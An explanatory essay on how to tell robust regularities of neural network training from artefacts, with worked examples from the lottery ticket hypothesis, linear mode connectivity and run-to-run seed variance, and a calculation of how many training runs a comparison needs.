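# Which regularities of neural network training hold whatever explains them

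## What it means for a training regularity to hold whatever explains it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them from examples. Giving a network more weights, more examples or more computing power reduces its error. Within one family of designs, the error follows a simple formula, called a scaling law, closely enough that engineers use it to decide how to allocate a computing budget.

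Nobody has settled why the formula holds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proposed explanations. Some researchers trace the formula to the geometry of the data, some to the way a network packs many features into limited room, and some to patterns already present in the tasks. The network's design and the training method may matter too. No theory yet predicts, across realistic settings, how fast the error will fall.

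An engineer can rely on the curve without knowing which of these accounts is right. The curve is a regularity, meaning a pattern in measured quantities of training or of trained networks that can be stated without saying why it occurs. An explanation is an account of what produces the pattern, and it should also predict something beyond that pattern. The two need different evidence, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

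### What happens in a training run

Simon and colleagues describe a training run by four ingredients. The architecture is the network itself, a chain of simple operations that turns an input (a picture, say, or the first half of a sentence) into an output, given the weights θ. The data are the example inputs, often with the right answers attached. The task is a loss L(θ), a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from what they should be. The learning rule then changes the weights to bring the loss down. Its basic form is gradient descent, which repeats one step over and over:

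θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest from the current weights, so subtracting it moves the weights downhill. The learning rate η scales the step. Most runs estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, because computing it over all of them is slow. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, which makes it much easier to analyse. Learning rules of this family are called optimizers. Some, such as Adam, also give each weight its own step size. The learning rate, the batch size and the network's width and depth are hyperparameters, which the experimenter chooses before training starts.

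Chance enters a run in at least two places, because the starting weights are random draws and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Two runs with the same code and different seeds finish with different weights, and sometimes with noticeably different behaviour, so a single run is one draw from a distribution. (Even the same seed does not always give the same run, since graphics processors can introduce a little randomness of their own.)

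A network can also reach almost zero loss on its training data, the examples it learns from, and still do badly on new ones. Researchers therefore keep other examples, the test data, out of training and measure the loss on those as well. Good performance on the test data is called generalization.

Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. In its simplest form, each step first multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, so a weight drifts towards zero unless the gradient keeps pushing it away. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most steeply. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. When sharpness is high, a small step in that direction changes the loss a lot.

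Sharpness also follows a pattern that researchers have only half explained. In full-batch gradient descent, it typically rises for a while and then levels off near 2/η, and both phases are equally easy to measure. Simon and colleagues report quantitative accounts of the levelling off that closely match experiments, but no comparable account of the rise for realistic networks.

### Laws that came before their reasons

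There is good precedent for accepting a law before anyone can explain it. Simon and colleagues note that the laws of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Faraday and Ohm all began as patterns in measurements, and that the deeper principles came later. Kepler's case is probably the most instructive. He wrongly thought that something like magnetism from the turning sun swept the planets along. His law of elliptical orbits survived that mistake because the evidence for it came from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars.

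But a list of famous laws leaves out the ones that failed. The Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, fitted the known planets and then Uranus, which Herschel found in 1781. It failed for Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 much closer to the Sun than the rule predicted. Nobody could explain the rule, so nobody could have known in advance where it would stop working. Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate measurements of a network obey no simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Searching for that quantity calls for some caution, because it can easily turn up a pattern that isn't there.

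A regularity holds whatever explains it only over the range where measurements alone support it. An explanation mostly adds information about where the regularity stops holding. Suppose a group trains fifty networks and finds that test loss falls as a fixed power of the amount of data. That finding remains true of those fifty networks even if the favoured theory of its cause is wrong. If the group then claims that the same power will hold for a thousand times more data, the measurements support the claim only in part. The rest of the support comes from a belief about the cause, and is lost if that belief turns out to be wrong.

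### What counts as finding it again

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, classify repeat studies by whether the data or the analysis changes. A result that recurs is reproducible if both stay the same, replicable if only the data change, robust if only the analysis changes (for instance, because someone has rewritten the code), and generalisable if both change.

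A similar scheme suits training regularities best. Reproduction means getting the same result by rerunning the original code on the original data, or by reanalysing the original data. Replication means testing the same claim with newly trained networks or newly collected data. Training new networks on the same pictures counts as replication because, for a claim about training, the data are the measurements taken from the runs. A robustness check repeats a test after changing a choice that should not matter if the claim is right.

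Others use these words differently, sometimes with the meanings swapped. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) uses "replicability" for a different team with the same setup, and "reproducibility" for a different team with a different setup. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the terminology and found similar conflicts across the literature, including between the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions and the paper's own. It also adopts the distinction that experiments can be reproduced but theories can only be corroborated, which deserves wider use.

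The distinctions matter because the weakest kind of repetition is also the easiest. Pineau and colleagues note that rerunning code that contains a mistake will reproduce the mistake, and they see real value in rebuilding a method from its description alone. They cite a 2019 study by Raff, who worked through 255 papers and replicated 63.5% of the results. The figure was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. The gap may exist because the papers left out details that only their authors could supply, or because authors who knew their results were shaky were less willing to reply. Pineau and colleagues raise both possibilities and leave open whether the field has a reproduction problem or a reporting problem.

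Checklists are aimed at the reporting problem. Pineau's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks authors whether they give:

- the range of hyperparameters they considered and how they picked the best
- the exact number of training and evaluation runs
- a clear definition of the measure
- an average together with its variation
- the running time and the computing equipment

NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, hosted much of this effort. Its 2022 checklist had authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and point to the section that supports the answer. By 2026 NeurIPS was rejecting papers without review if they left out the checklist. These measures get authors to disclose information about their work, but they don't ensure that anyone checks it. At the 2019 conference, reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code and 2,255 times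 that they had looked at the code.

Preregistration addresses a different weakness by stopping researchers from passing off a pattern they found in the results as one they predicted. Before seeing any results, the researcher deposits a dated document that states the hypothesis, the measure, the planned runs and the analysis, so that anyone can later compare the plan with the paper. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) lists preregistration among the scientific habits that deep learning should adopt. It would take little effort because small networks train quickly, but that speed also makes it easy to cheat by running the experiment before registering it.

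The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge rewards people for repeating published studies. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Pineau started it in 2018 as a small community experiment, and it became an official conference track in 2026. Its organisers reject the idea that a paper simply is or isn't reproducible, and they value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and that it concern work published since the start of 2025. The organisers strongly recommend sharing code but don't require it. The date limit excludes the papers that introduced scaling laws, double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again as networks grow) and grokking (generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training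 data), all of which appeared before 2023.

A failed replication is harder to publish outside the challenge. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines have a category for negative results, but the result has to contradict a widely held belief. A group that looks for a minor pattern and doesn't find it will struggle to publish there, so an absence of reported failures is weak evidence that a pattern holds.

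### Four questions for any finding

Four questions cover most of what one wants to know about a reported regularity. Does it recur across seeds? Does it recur across architectures, data and optimizers? Have independent groups found it? Does it still hold if a given explanation for it fails?

Rerunning training with different random seeds is the easiest test of a regularity and the strictest. A pattern that appears in one run and in none of the next ten is usually not a regularity.

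Changing the architecture, the data or the optimizer is a less severe test, because a failure usually narrows a finding rather than refuting it. For example, "networks do this" might become "small networks do this on arithmetic problems, if the weight decay is right". The narrower claim may be true but much less interesting.

Replication by independent groups protects against problems that researchers cannot see in their own work, such as a bug in shared code or a preparation step that nobody wrote down. Two groups that run the same code are not independent in this sense, because both would have any bug in it.

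More runs of the same sort will not show whether a finding would still hold if its explanation were wrong. Testing this requires a setting in which the explanation implies that the pattern should vanish. If the pattern is still there, this is evidence against the explanation, and the regularity is better supported than before. A finding can also depend on a theory less visibly, through a measure that only makes sense if the theory is right. If a researcher counts a network's "features" with a formula taken from a particular theory of features and that theory turns out to be wrong, the researcher has no finding left, even if the count was consistent across many seeds.

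### Universal behaviour and edge cases

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about how much will pass all four. Part of their case for a coming theory is that very different systems behave alike. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images once researchers match their computing power, data and training recipes. Image generators built on different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks that differ in seed, width or even training task often form similar internal representations, and the similarity grows with size and performance. If many different systems show the same behaviour, they argue, its cause must lie in what the systems share, and a simple explanation probably exists.

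This seems right as far as it goes, but Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have become more common as the field has converged on best practices. Networks trained with similar recipes on similar data will, unsurprisingly, be similar. A regularity that arose this way would still be a regularity, but it would be about current practice and might disappear when practice changes. Simon and colleagues also concede that nobody knows the full range of settings in which representations converge, and that recent work finds the convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

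Jeffares and van der Schaar are much less impressed by a different set of examples, which are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. The last holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could match its accuracy if trained alone. A total of 149 papers from the 2024 NeurIPS conference mention these phenomena by name. Yet double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models scale, and grokking appears mostly on small artificial problems. Lottery tickets do seem to exist, but the standard way to find one is to train the large network first, so finding one doesn't avoid that training. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that these are edge cases, and that researchers have spent too much effort on narrow explanations made to fit each one. They do think the phenomena are useful for testing broad theories, as when double descent led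 researchers to rethink the old rule that error must rise once a model grows too complex.

The two papers conflict less than their tone suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar selected cases that rarely arise in practice, so their survey cannot show that regularities in general are rare. They allow that many more surprising phenomena presumably lie outside their scope. They also judge phenomena by usefulness, and a pattern that seldom appears in commercial training may still be real where it does appear, even though its range is narrow.

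Their best argument is a deliberately absurd example. They took one standard example of double descent and one of grokking, rounded the networks' weights to whole numbers, and counted the primes. In both cases the count tracked test performance, although computing it doesn't require the test answers. The result also passes the easiest of the four tests to run, since they averaged it over ten seeds. One could mistake it for evidence of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data.

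The prime count depends on the size of the weights, because neither 0 nor 1 is prime and a weight has to reach about 1.5 before it rounds to the first prime, 2. In the grokking example, the weights start close to zero and grow late in training, which is also when test accuracy rises. In the double descent example, the networks get larger along the horizontal axis, so there are more weights to count. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that even weight size would be a very useful explanation.

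The curves do match, but this is almost no evidence for the prime account. Researchers can compute an enormous number of quantities from a network, and many of them rise or fall steadily during training, so a researcher who already has the curve can nearly always find a quantity that follows it. A correct prediction for a setting in which the rival accounts disagree would count as evidence. For example, a network that starts with large weights should contain many primes from the first step, however badly it does on the test data, so this experiment would quickly refute the prime account. Simon and colleagues similarly ask that a theory of scaling laws predict the exponent, which determines how fast the loss falls, before anyone has measured it.

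## How to state a finding so that it can fail

To test the claim that large networks contain small ones that are just as good, we first have to define "small" and "just as good". A testable claim about training specifies what to measure, the conditions under which the pattern should appear, what to compare the result with, and how large a difference still counts as agreement. It does not include an explanation of why the pattern occurs.

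The lottery ticket hypothesis is a useful case to practise on, since its first version had most of these parts and researchers still disagreed for years about whether it was true. Engineers had long known that they could prune a trained network, deleting most of its weights (often 90%), and keep its accuracy. But a network that had the pruned shape from the start usually trained badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the pruned network trained well if each surviving weight started from its original random value in the large network. They proposed that dense (unpruned) networks generally contain such subnetworks.

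### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
5. Train what is left, then go back to step 3.

A mask m records which weights survive, with a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each deleted one. Multiplying the initial weights θ₀ by the mask, entry by entry, gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the original weights, which is about 51% after three rounds and about 11% after ten.

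Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and averaged five runs. With 21% of its weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network did. As they removed more weights, accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% were left. They then kept the mask but drew new random initial weights. With 21% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest held-out loss 2.5 times faster from the original initial weights than from the new ones, and ended half a percentage point more accurate.

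### Turning the hypothesis into a claim

The formal lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask leaves a subnetwork that reaches its lowest held-out loss in no more steps than the full network, has at least the same test accuracy, and has far fewer weights. The measure and the comparison are clear and the tolerance is zero, but "far fewer" is vague. The claim also needs a comparison with random pruning, because matching the full network is not a discovery if random deletion achieves it too. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that one image network, VGG-16, could lose up to 83% of its weights at random and still reach the full network's accuracy, provided the weights were deleted at a suitable point in training.

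The claim that some mask exists is harder to refute. LeNet has 2 to the power of 266,000 possible masks, too many for any search to show that none of them works. Theory makes refutation even less likely. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reviews proofs that, for any given target network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it without any training. So if a good small network exists, some mask of a large enough random network will come close to it.

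A claim about the procedure can fail. One such claim is that, on this network with this training recipe, ten rounds of pruning leave a subnetwork whose test accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's and more than 0.5 points above that of the same subnetwork with new random weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used the 0.2 margin, and the 0.5 comes from *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021).

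The wording should also not assume the explanation. "Winning ticket" implies that the subnetwork succeeds because its initial weights were lucky, which is disputed. "Matching subnetwork", the term Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues adopted for their broader experiments, describes only the measurement.

People who discuss the hypothesis often run together four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What would count against it |
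|---|---|
| Small matching subnetworks exist at initialization | Pruning returns subnetworks that do no better than random ones |
| Their original initial weights matter | New random weights under the same mask do equally well |
| Researchers can find them before training | Methods that skip training keep losing to pruning after training |
| They explain why large networks train well | Large networks train well without containing any |

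### Original weights and the learning rate

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, repeated the comparison between original and new initial weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their results for the network ResNet-50, with 80% of the weights pruned in one go and five runs per setting, were:

| Learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original weights | Pruned, new random weights |
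|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The original weights help at the low learning rate. At the high rate, which is standard for this task, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. New random weights at the high rate also beat the original weights at the low rate, so anyone who only wants an accurate small network has no reason to keep the original weights here. When Liu and colleagues pruned whole channels instead of individual weights, the original weights gave no advantage at either rate.

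Frankle and Carbin had also found that pruning their deeper networks produced no winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1. On VGG-19, it did produce them at that rate once they added warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training. They agreed that new random weights work well when up to 80% of that network is pruned, but reported that the original weights matter beyond that, and they found winning tickets at up to 98.5% pruning. The two groups' results are compatible once each group states its learning rate and pruning level.

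The low-learning-rate condition itself depends on the training labels. *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (2022) confirms that pruned networks lose accuracy as the learning rate rises, while the full network does not. But after the experimenters randomly changed a large share of the training labels, the pruned networks' accuracy generally kept improving as the learning rate rose.

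Ma and colleagues pointed out that whether a subnetwork matches the full network depends on how well the full network is trained. They trained ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005. After 78 epochs, or passes through the data, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the subnetwork 87.1%, and the subnetwork with new weights 80.3%. After 160 epochs, they reached 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%. The subnetwork's shortfall grew from 0.9 points to 2.2 because the full network gained more from the extra training. With a tolerance of one point, the subnetwork would match the full network in the short run but not in the long one. With the half-point tolerance that Ma and colleagues set for CIFAR-10, it would match in neither. A well-trained full network reaches 92.3%, so matching the full network in either run seems a fairly easy test.

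Their stricter definition therefore requires the subnetwork to match the full network at its best, and to beat both a smaller dense network with the same number of weights and a copy of itself with new random weights. They found no subnetwork that met every condition, though some met all but the first. Three years later, *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed the lack of an agreed experimental setting as an obstacle.

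### Rewinding to an early step

The finding failed more clearly on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. The subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.4% reached with new random weights.

The remedy, weight rewinding, changes step 4 by returning the surviving weights to their values at some early training step k instead of to θ₀. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) rewound ResNet-50 to a point 4.4% of the way through training and obtained a subnetwork with 70% fewer weights and no loss of accuracy. They achieved the same reduction for Inception-v3 by rewinding to 3.5%, and a 50% reduction for SqueezeNet by rewinding to 6.6%.

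They revised the hypothesis to fit the evidence. In the revised version, there is a step k, soon after training starts, from which a sparse subnetwork can finish training alone and match the full network. This is a different claim, because the weights at step k are no longer random and already carry some information from the data. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that the evidence strongly supports the original hypothesis and that the phenomenon exists broadly. That seems fair for small networks, and for medium-sized ones with a gentle learning rate. For ImageNet networks with standard training, the evidence from pruning supports only the revised version.

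### When a straight line joins two networks

Rewinding works, but why does it take 4% of training in one network and none in another? Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found a measurement that separates the cases. They train a network to step k, make two copies, and finish training each copy with the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. This gives two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. They then compute the error E of networks along the straight line between them:

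barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], with α between 0 and 1

At α = ½, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two copies. Nobody trained this averaged network, so it has no obvious reason to work. If the barrier is close to zero at every α, the copies have linear mode connectivity and the network at step k is stable. The later randomness then no longer affects which connected low-error region the network ends up in. The experimenters checked 30 values of α, averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and data order, and counted a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

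Of the full networks they tested, only LeNet was stable from the first step. For the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing when the copies separated at initialization. All of them became stable later:

| Network and data | Full network becomes stable | Pruned subnetwork becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
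| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, and that alone might have produced this pattern. The experimenters checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair a full training run after the split, and the barriers hardly changed.

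Stability closely follows the success of pruning. At the heaviest pruning levels where a match was possible, subnetworks reset to θ₀ matched the full network's accuracy in exactly the cases where they were stable: LeNet, and the versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a low learning rate or warmup. In the four networks in the table, which used standard training, the subnetworks were not stable and did not match the full network. When the experimenters rewound these subnetworks to later steps, accuracy recovered at about the point where stability appeared. It is encouraging that low learning rates and warmup also removed the barrier, because Frankle and Carbin had chosen them for making pruning work, before anyone had looked at connectivity.

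The rule has limits. In ResNet-20, stability and matching occur together when between 51% and 13% of the weights are left, but pruning beats random deletion over a wider range, from 80% down to 13%. Stability also doesn't guarantee full accuracy, because randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks were nearly stable and still fell short of it. The test saves no work either, because it requires the mask, which comes from training the full network, and then two complete training runs of the subnetwork, by which time its accuracy is known. The rule is useful as a second regularity that identifies where the first one holds, without depending on any theory of lucky weights.

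### Finding the subnetwork before training

The hypothesis appealed commercially because engineers might train only the small network and avoid most of the computation. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested three methods designed for this (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow) and a simpler one that deletes the smallest initial weights. All four generally beat random deletion. On VGG-16, the best of them could remove up to 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random deletion before training and 93% for pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none could remove more weights than random deletion could without losing accuracy.

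The experimenters then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer lost the same number of weights but different ones. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods' choice of individual weights therefore adds nothing beyond their choice of how much to remove from each layer. Shuffling the mask from pruning after training does lower accuracy, so that mask contains information about which individual weights to keep, and this information apparently comes from training. Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to find such subnetworks before training.

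### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

A mask from one network usually works badly on another with different initial weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, traced part of this to the order of the hidden units. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so two runs can learn much the same thing with the units in a different order. When the researchers reordered the mask to fit the new network, accuracy rose significantly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The original weights may therefore matter partly because the mask was made for their order, and less because their values were lucky.

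*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that hold a probability distribution for each weight. The original ticket did best in every case, by a wide margin in a small vision transformer. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, tickets with new weights or a mask shuffled within layers did nearly as well, which suggests that the share of weights kept in each layer accounts for much of the performance there. How much the original weights matter therefore depends on the architecture as well as the learning rate.

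Researchers also use the word "ticket" for claims that need separate evidence. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random subset of the weights is enough when applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. That may be useful, but it is little evidence about random initial weights.

Two recent papers examine what a ticket preserves. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes tickets as a sparse approximation of the trained network's top singular vectors, the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly. Networks that share these directions also tend to be connected by a straight line of low error, so one account might explain both regularities. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used an artificial task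 in which they could read off the features a network learns. Winning tickets started out close to the final features, and a search based on that closeness often found better tickets than standard methods. This supports the explanation, but so far only on a toy problem.

Frankle and Carbin's broadest claim has the least support. They conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks train more easily because they contain more candidates. They labelled this untested, and none of the experiments above tests it directly. ResNet-50 trains well on ImageNet even though pruning finds no matching subnetwork in its initial weights. This counts somewhat against the conjecture, but a defender can always reply that the search missed one. To state the conjecture so that it can fail, someone would have to predict how the number of trainable subnetworks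 grows with network size and how much each increase should improve accuracy.

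## How to tell a pattern from run-to-run variation

At the standard learning rate, Liu and colleagues' pruned ResNet-50 scored 0.1 percentage points higher with its original weights. This is no evidence that the weights helped, because the spread between runs was larger. Any reported pattern has to be compared in this way with the differences between runs that differ only in their seed. The usual measure of these differences is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one run and the average of many.

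Published rankings sometimes change when programs are rerun with many random seeds. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes how Reimers and Gurevych reran two leading programs for finding names in text. The published scores were 90.94% and 91.21%, but over many seeds the program with the lower published score did better.

### What differs between two identical runs

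Two runs that the experimenter regards as identical can still differ in:

- the initial weights
- the order of the examples
- augmentation, meaning random alterations to the examples, such as flipping a picture
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- the split of the data into training and test sets
- the search for good hyperparameters
- the hardware and software

Ravi, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel, and that rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order of those calculations. Software libraries also generate random numbers differently, so the same seed can start different runs in two libraries.

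An experimenter can measure one source of variation by giving each source its own seed, then varying that source's seed while holding the others fixed. Repeating the run with every seed fixed measures the variation from the hardware. Varying all the seeds together gives the total variation, which is the figure needed to compare two methods.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this on five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining objects in them, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They ran 200 seeds for each source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set at random each time and tested on examples left out of it.

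Resampling the data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation), about the same as the order of the examples. The group also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, and on average this caused as much variance as the initial weights. Researchers commonly vary only the initial weights, so they miss most of the variation. For the language tasks, though, the group always started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and randomized only its final layer. Their results therefore don't show how much the initial weights matter in pretraining.

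The contributions of separate sources of randomness don't add up to the total variation, because one source can produce about the full amount by itself. Jordan (2023) showed this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. In runs of 4 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, against 0.45 when all three varied. In runs of 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, and varying only the data order or only the augmentation also produced about the full amount.

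Jordan multiplied a single random weight by 1.001 at the start and trained for 128 epochs. The altered and unaltered networks gave different predictions on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with entirely different seeds. Training amplifies any small difference until the two runs differ almost as much as runs with different seeds. Earlier studies disagreed about whether initial weights or data order matter more, and for long runs the question may have no answer.

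### Lucky seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tested how much the random seed can change a result. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run, and then ran 500 seeds for twice as long. For ImageNet he used three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each, so only the new final layer and the later training varied. The last column below gives the gap between best and worst expected from a bell curve with the same standard deviation and number of runs, and is not from his paper.

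| Setting | Seeds | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst and best | Gap | Gap expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01%, 90.83% | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14%, 91.41% | 1.27 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25%, 75.69% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 74.98%, 75.35% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
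| ImageNet, self-supervised transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63%, 77.09% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The extreme seeds that Picard called black swans look quite ordinary, since 10,000 draws from a bell curve will include values almost four standard deviations from the average on both sides. His practical worry still holds, because computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and most authors adjust their models many times before submitting. Each adjustment is also a new draw, so the field searches for lucky seeds without meaning to, and a gain of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 would impress many reviewers.

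Picard also concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by dividing the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If a seed produces a better network, the network should do well on both halves. Across 60,000 runs of 64 epochs, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

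Jordan's explanation is that each network makes its mistakes almost independently from one image to the next. Suppose a fraction εᵢ of all trained networks gets image i wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images is

predicted variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 points and the observed one 0.149. Jordan proved that the small excess measures the real differences between networks, meaning differences in accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar images:

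real variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − predicted variance)

This gives a real standard deviation of 0.033 points, and a similar calculation for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet gives 0.034. The real variance on CIFAR-10 is about a twentieth of the observed variance. The rest arises because 10,000 images are a small sample and each network happens to get a slightly different set of borderline images right.

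This result holds only if training is long enough and stable. After only 4 epochs, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points out of an observed 0.56, so the seeds that scored higher really did produce better networks. Picard's networks were less accurate than Jordan's, and more of their spread may have been real. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognize paraphrases, with 1,000 runs each, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose training was less stable. Rerunning training and keeping the best network is therefore worthwhile for the larger model, but for the smaller one it mostly overfits the validation data.

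Finally, runs vary more when the test images don't resemble the training images. The 1,000 ImageNet networks differed by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. A claim about how networks handle unfamiliar data needs a measurement of run-to-run variation on that data, because the familiar test set would greatly understate it.

### Same accuracy, different answers

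Average accuracy can be stable across runs even when predictions on individual images vary. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Someone who trained a single network and looked at its prediction for either image would learn little about whether the next network would classify that image correctly.

Jiang and colleagues found that two trained copies of a typical network disagree about as often as each one makes an error. Jordan gives a short proof that depends on a property called calibration, which means that among images that 30% of trained networks label "cat", about 30% are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and class. The proof works whatever the reason trained networks are calibrated, so the rule holds wherever measurements show that they are.

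Finer measurements can therefore vary much more than coarse ones. According to Coakley and Gundersen, Pham and colleagues found that hardware and software differences alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Similarly, networks trained the same way may reach 94% accuracy with every seed but recognize a particular image of a frog with only half of the seeds. Abilities that networks acquire with only some seeds raise the same difficulty.

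### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two training methods really differ by δ, and each has a standard deviation of σ between runs. With N runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/N). The usual 5% test counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

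N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

With a standard deviation of 0.2 points and a difference of 0.1, σ/δ is 2 and the experiment needs about 63 runs per method. A difference of 0.2 points needs 16 runs, and a difference of 0.05 needs 251. Five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. In practice the difference must be slightly larger, because the standard deviation is uncertain with so few runs.

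Enlarging the test set can take fewer resources than training more networks. By Jordan's figures for CIFAR-10, detecting a 0.1-point difference takes about 35 runs per method. Ten times as many test images would reduce the test set's contribution to the standard deviation from 0.145 to about 0.046 points. Including the real differences between networks, the total standard deviation would be about 0.056 points, and five or six runs per method might be enough.

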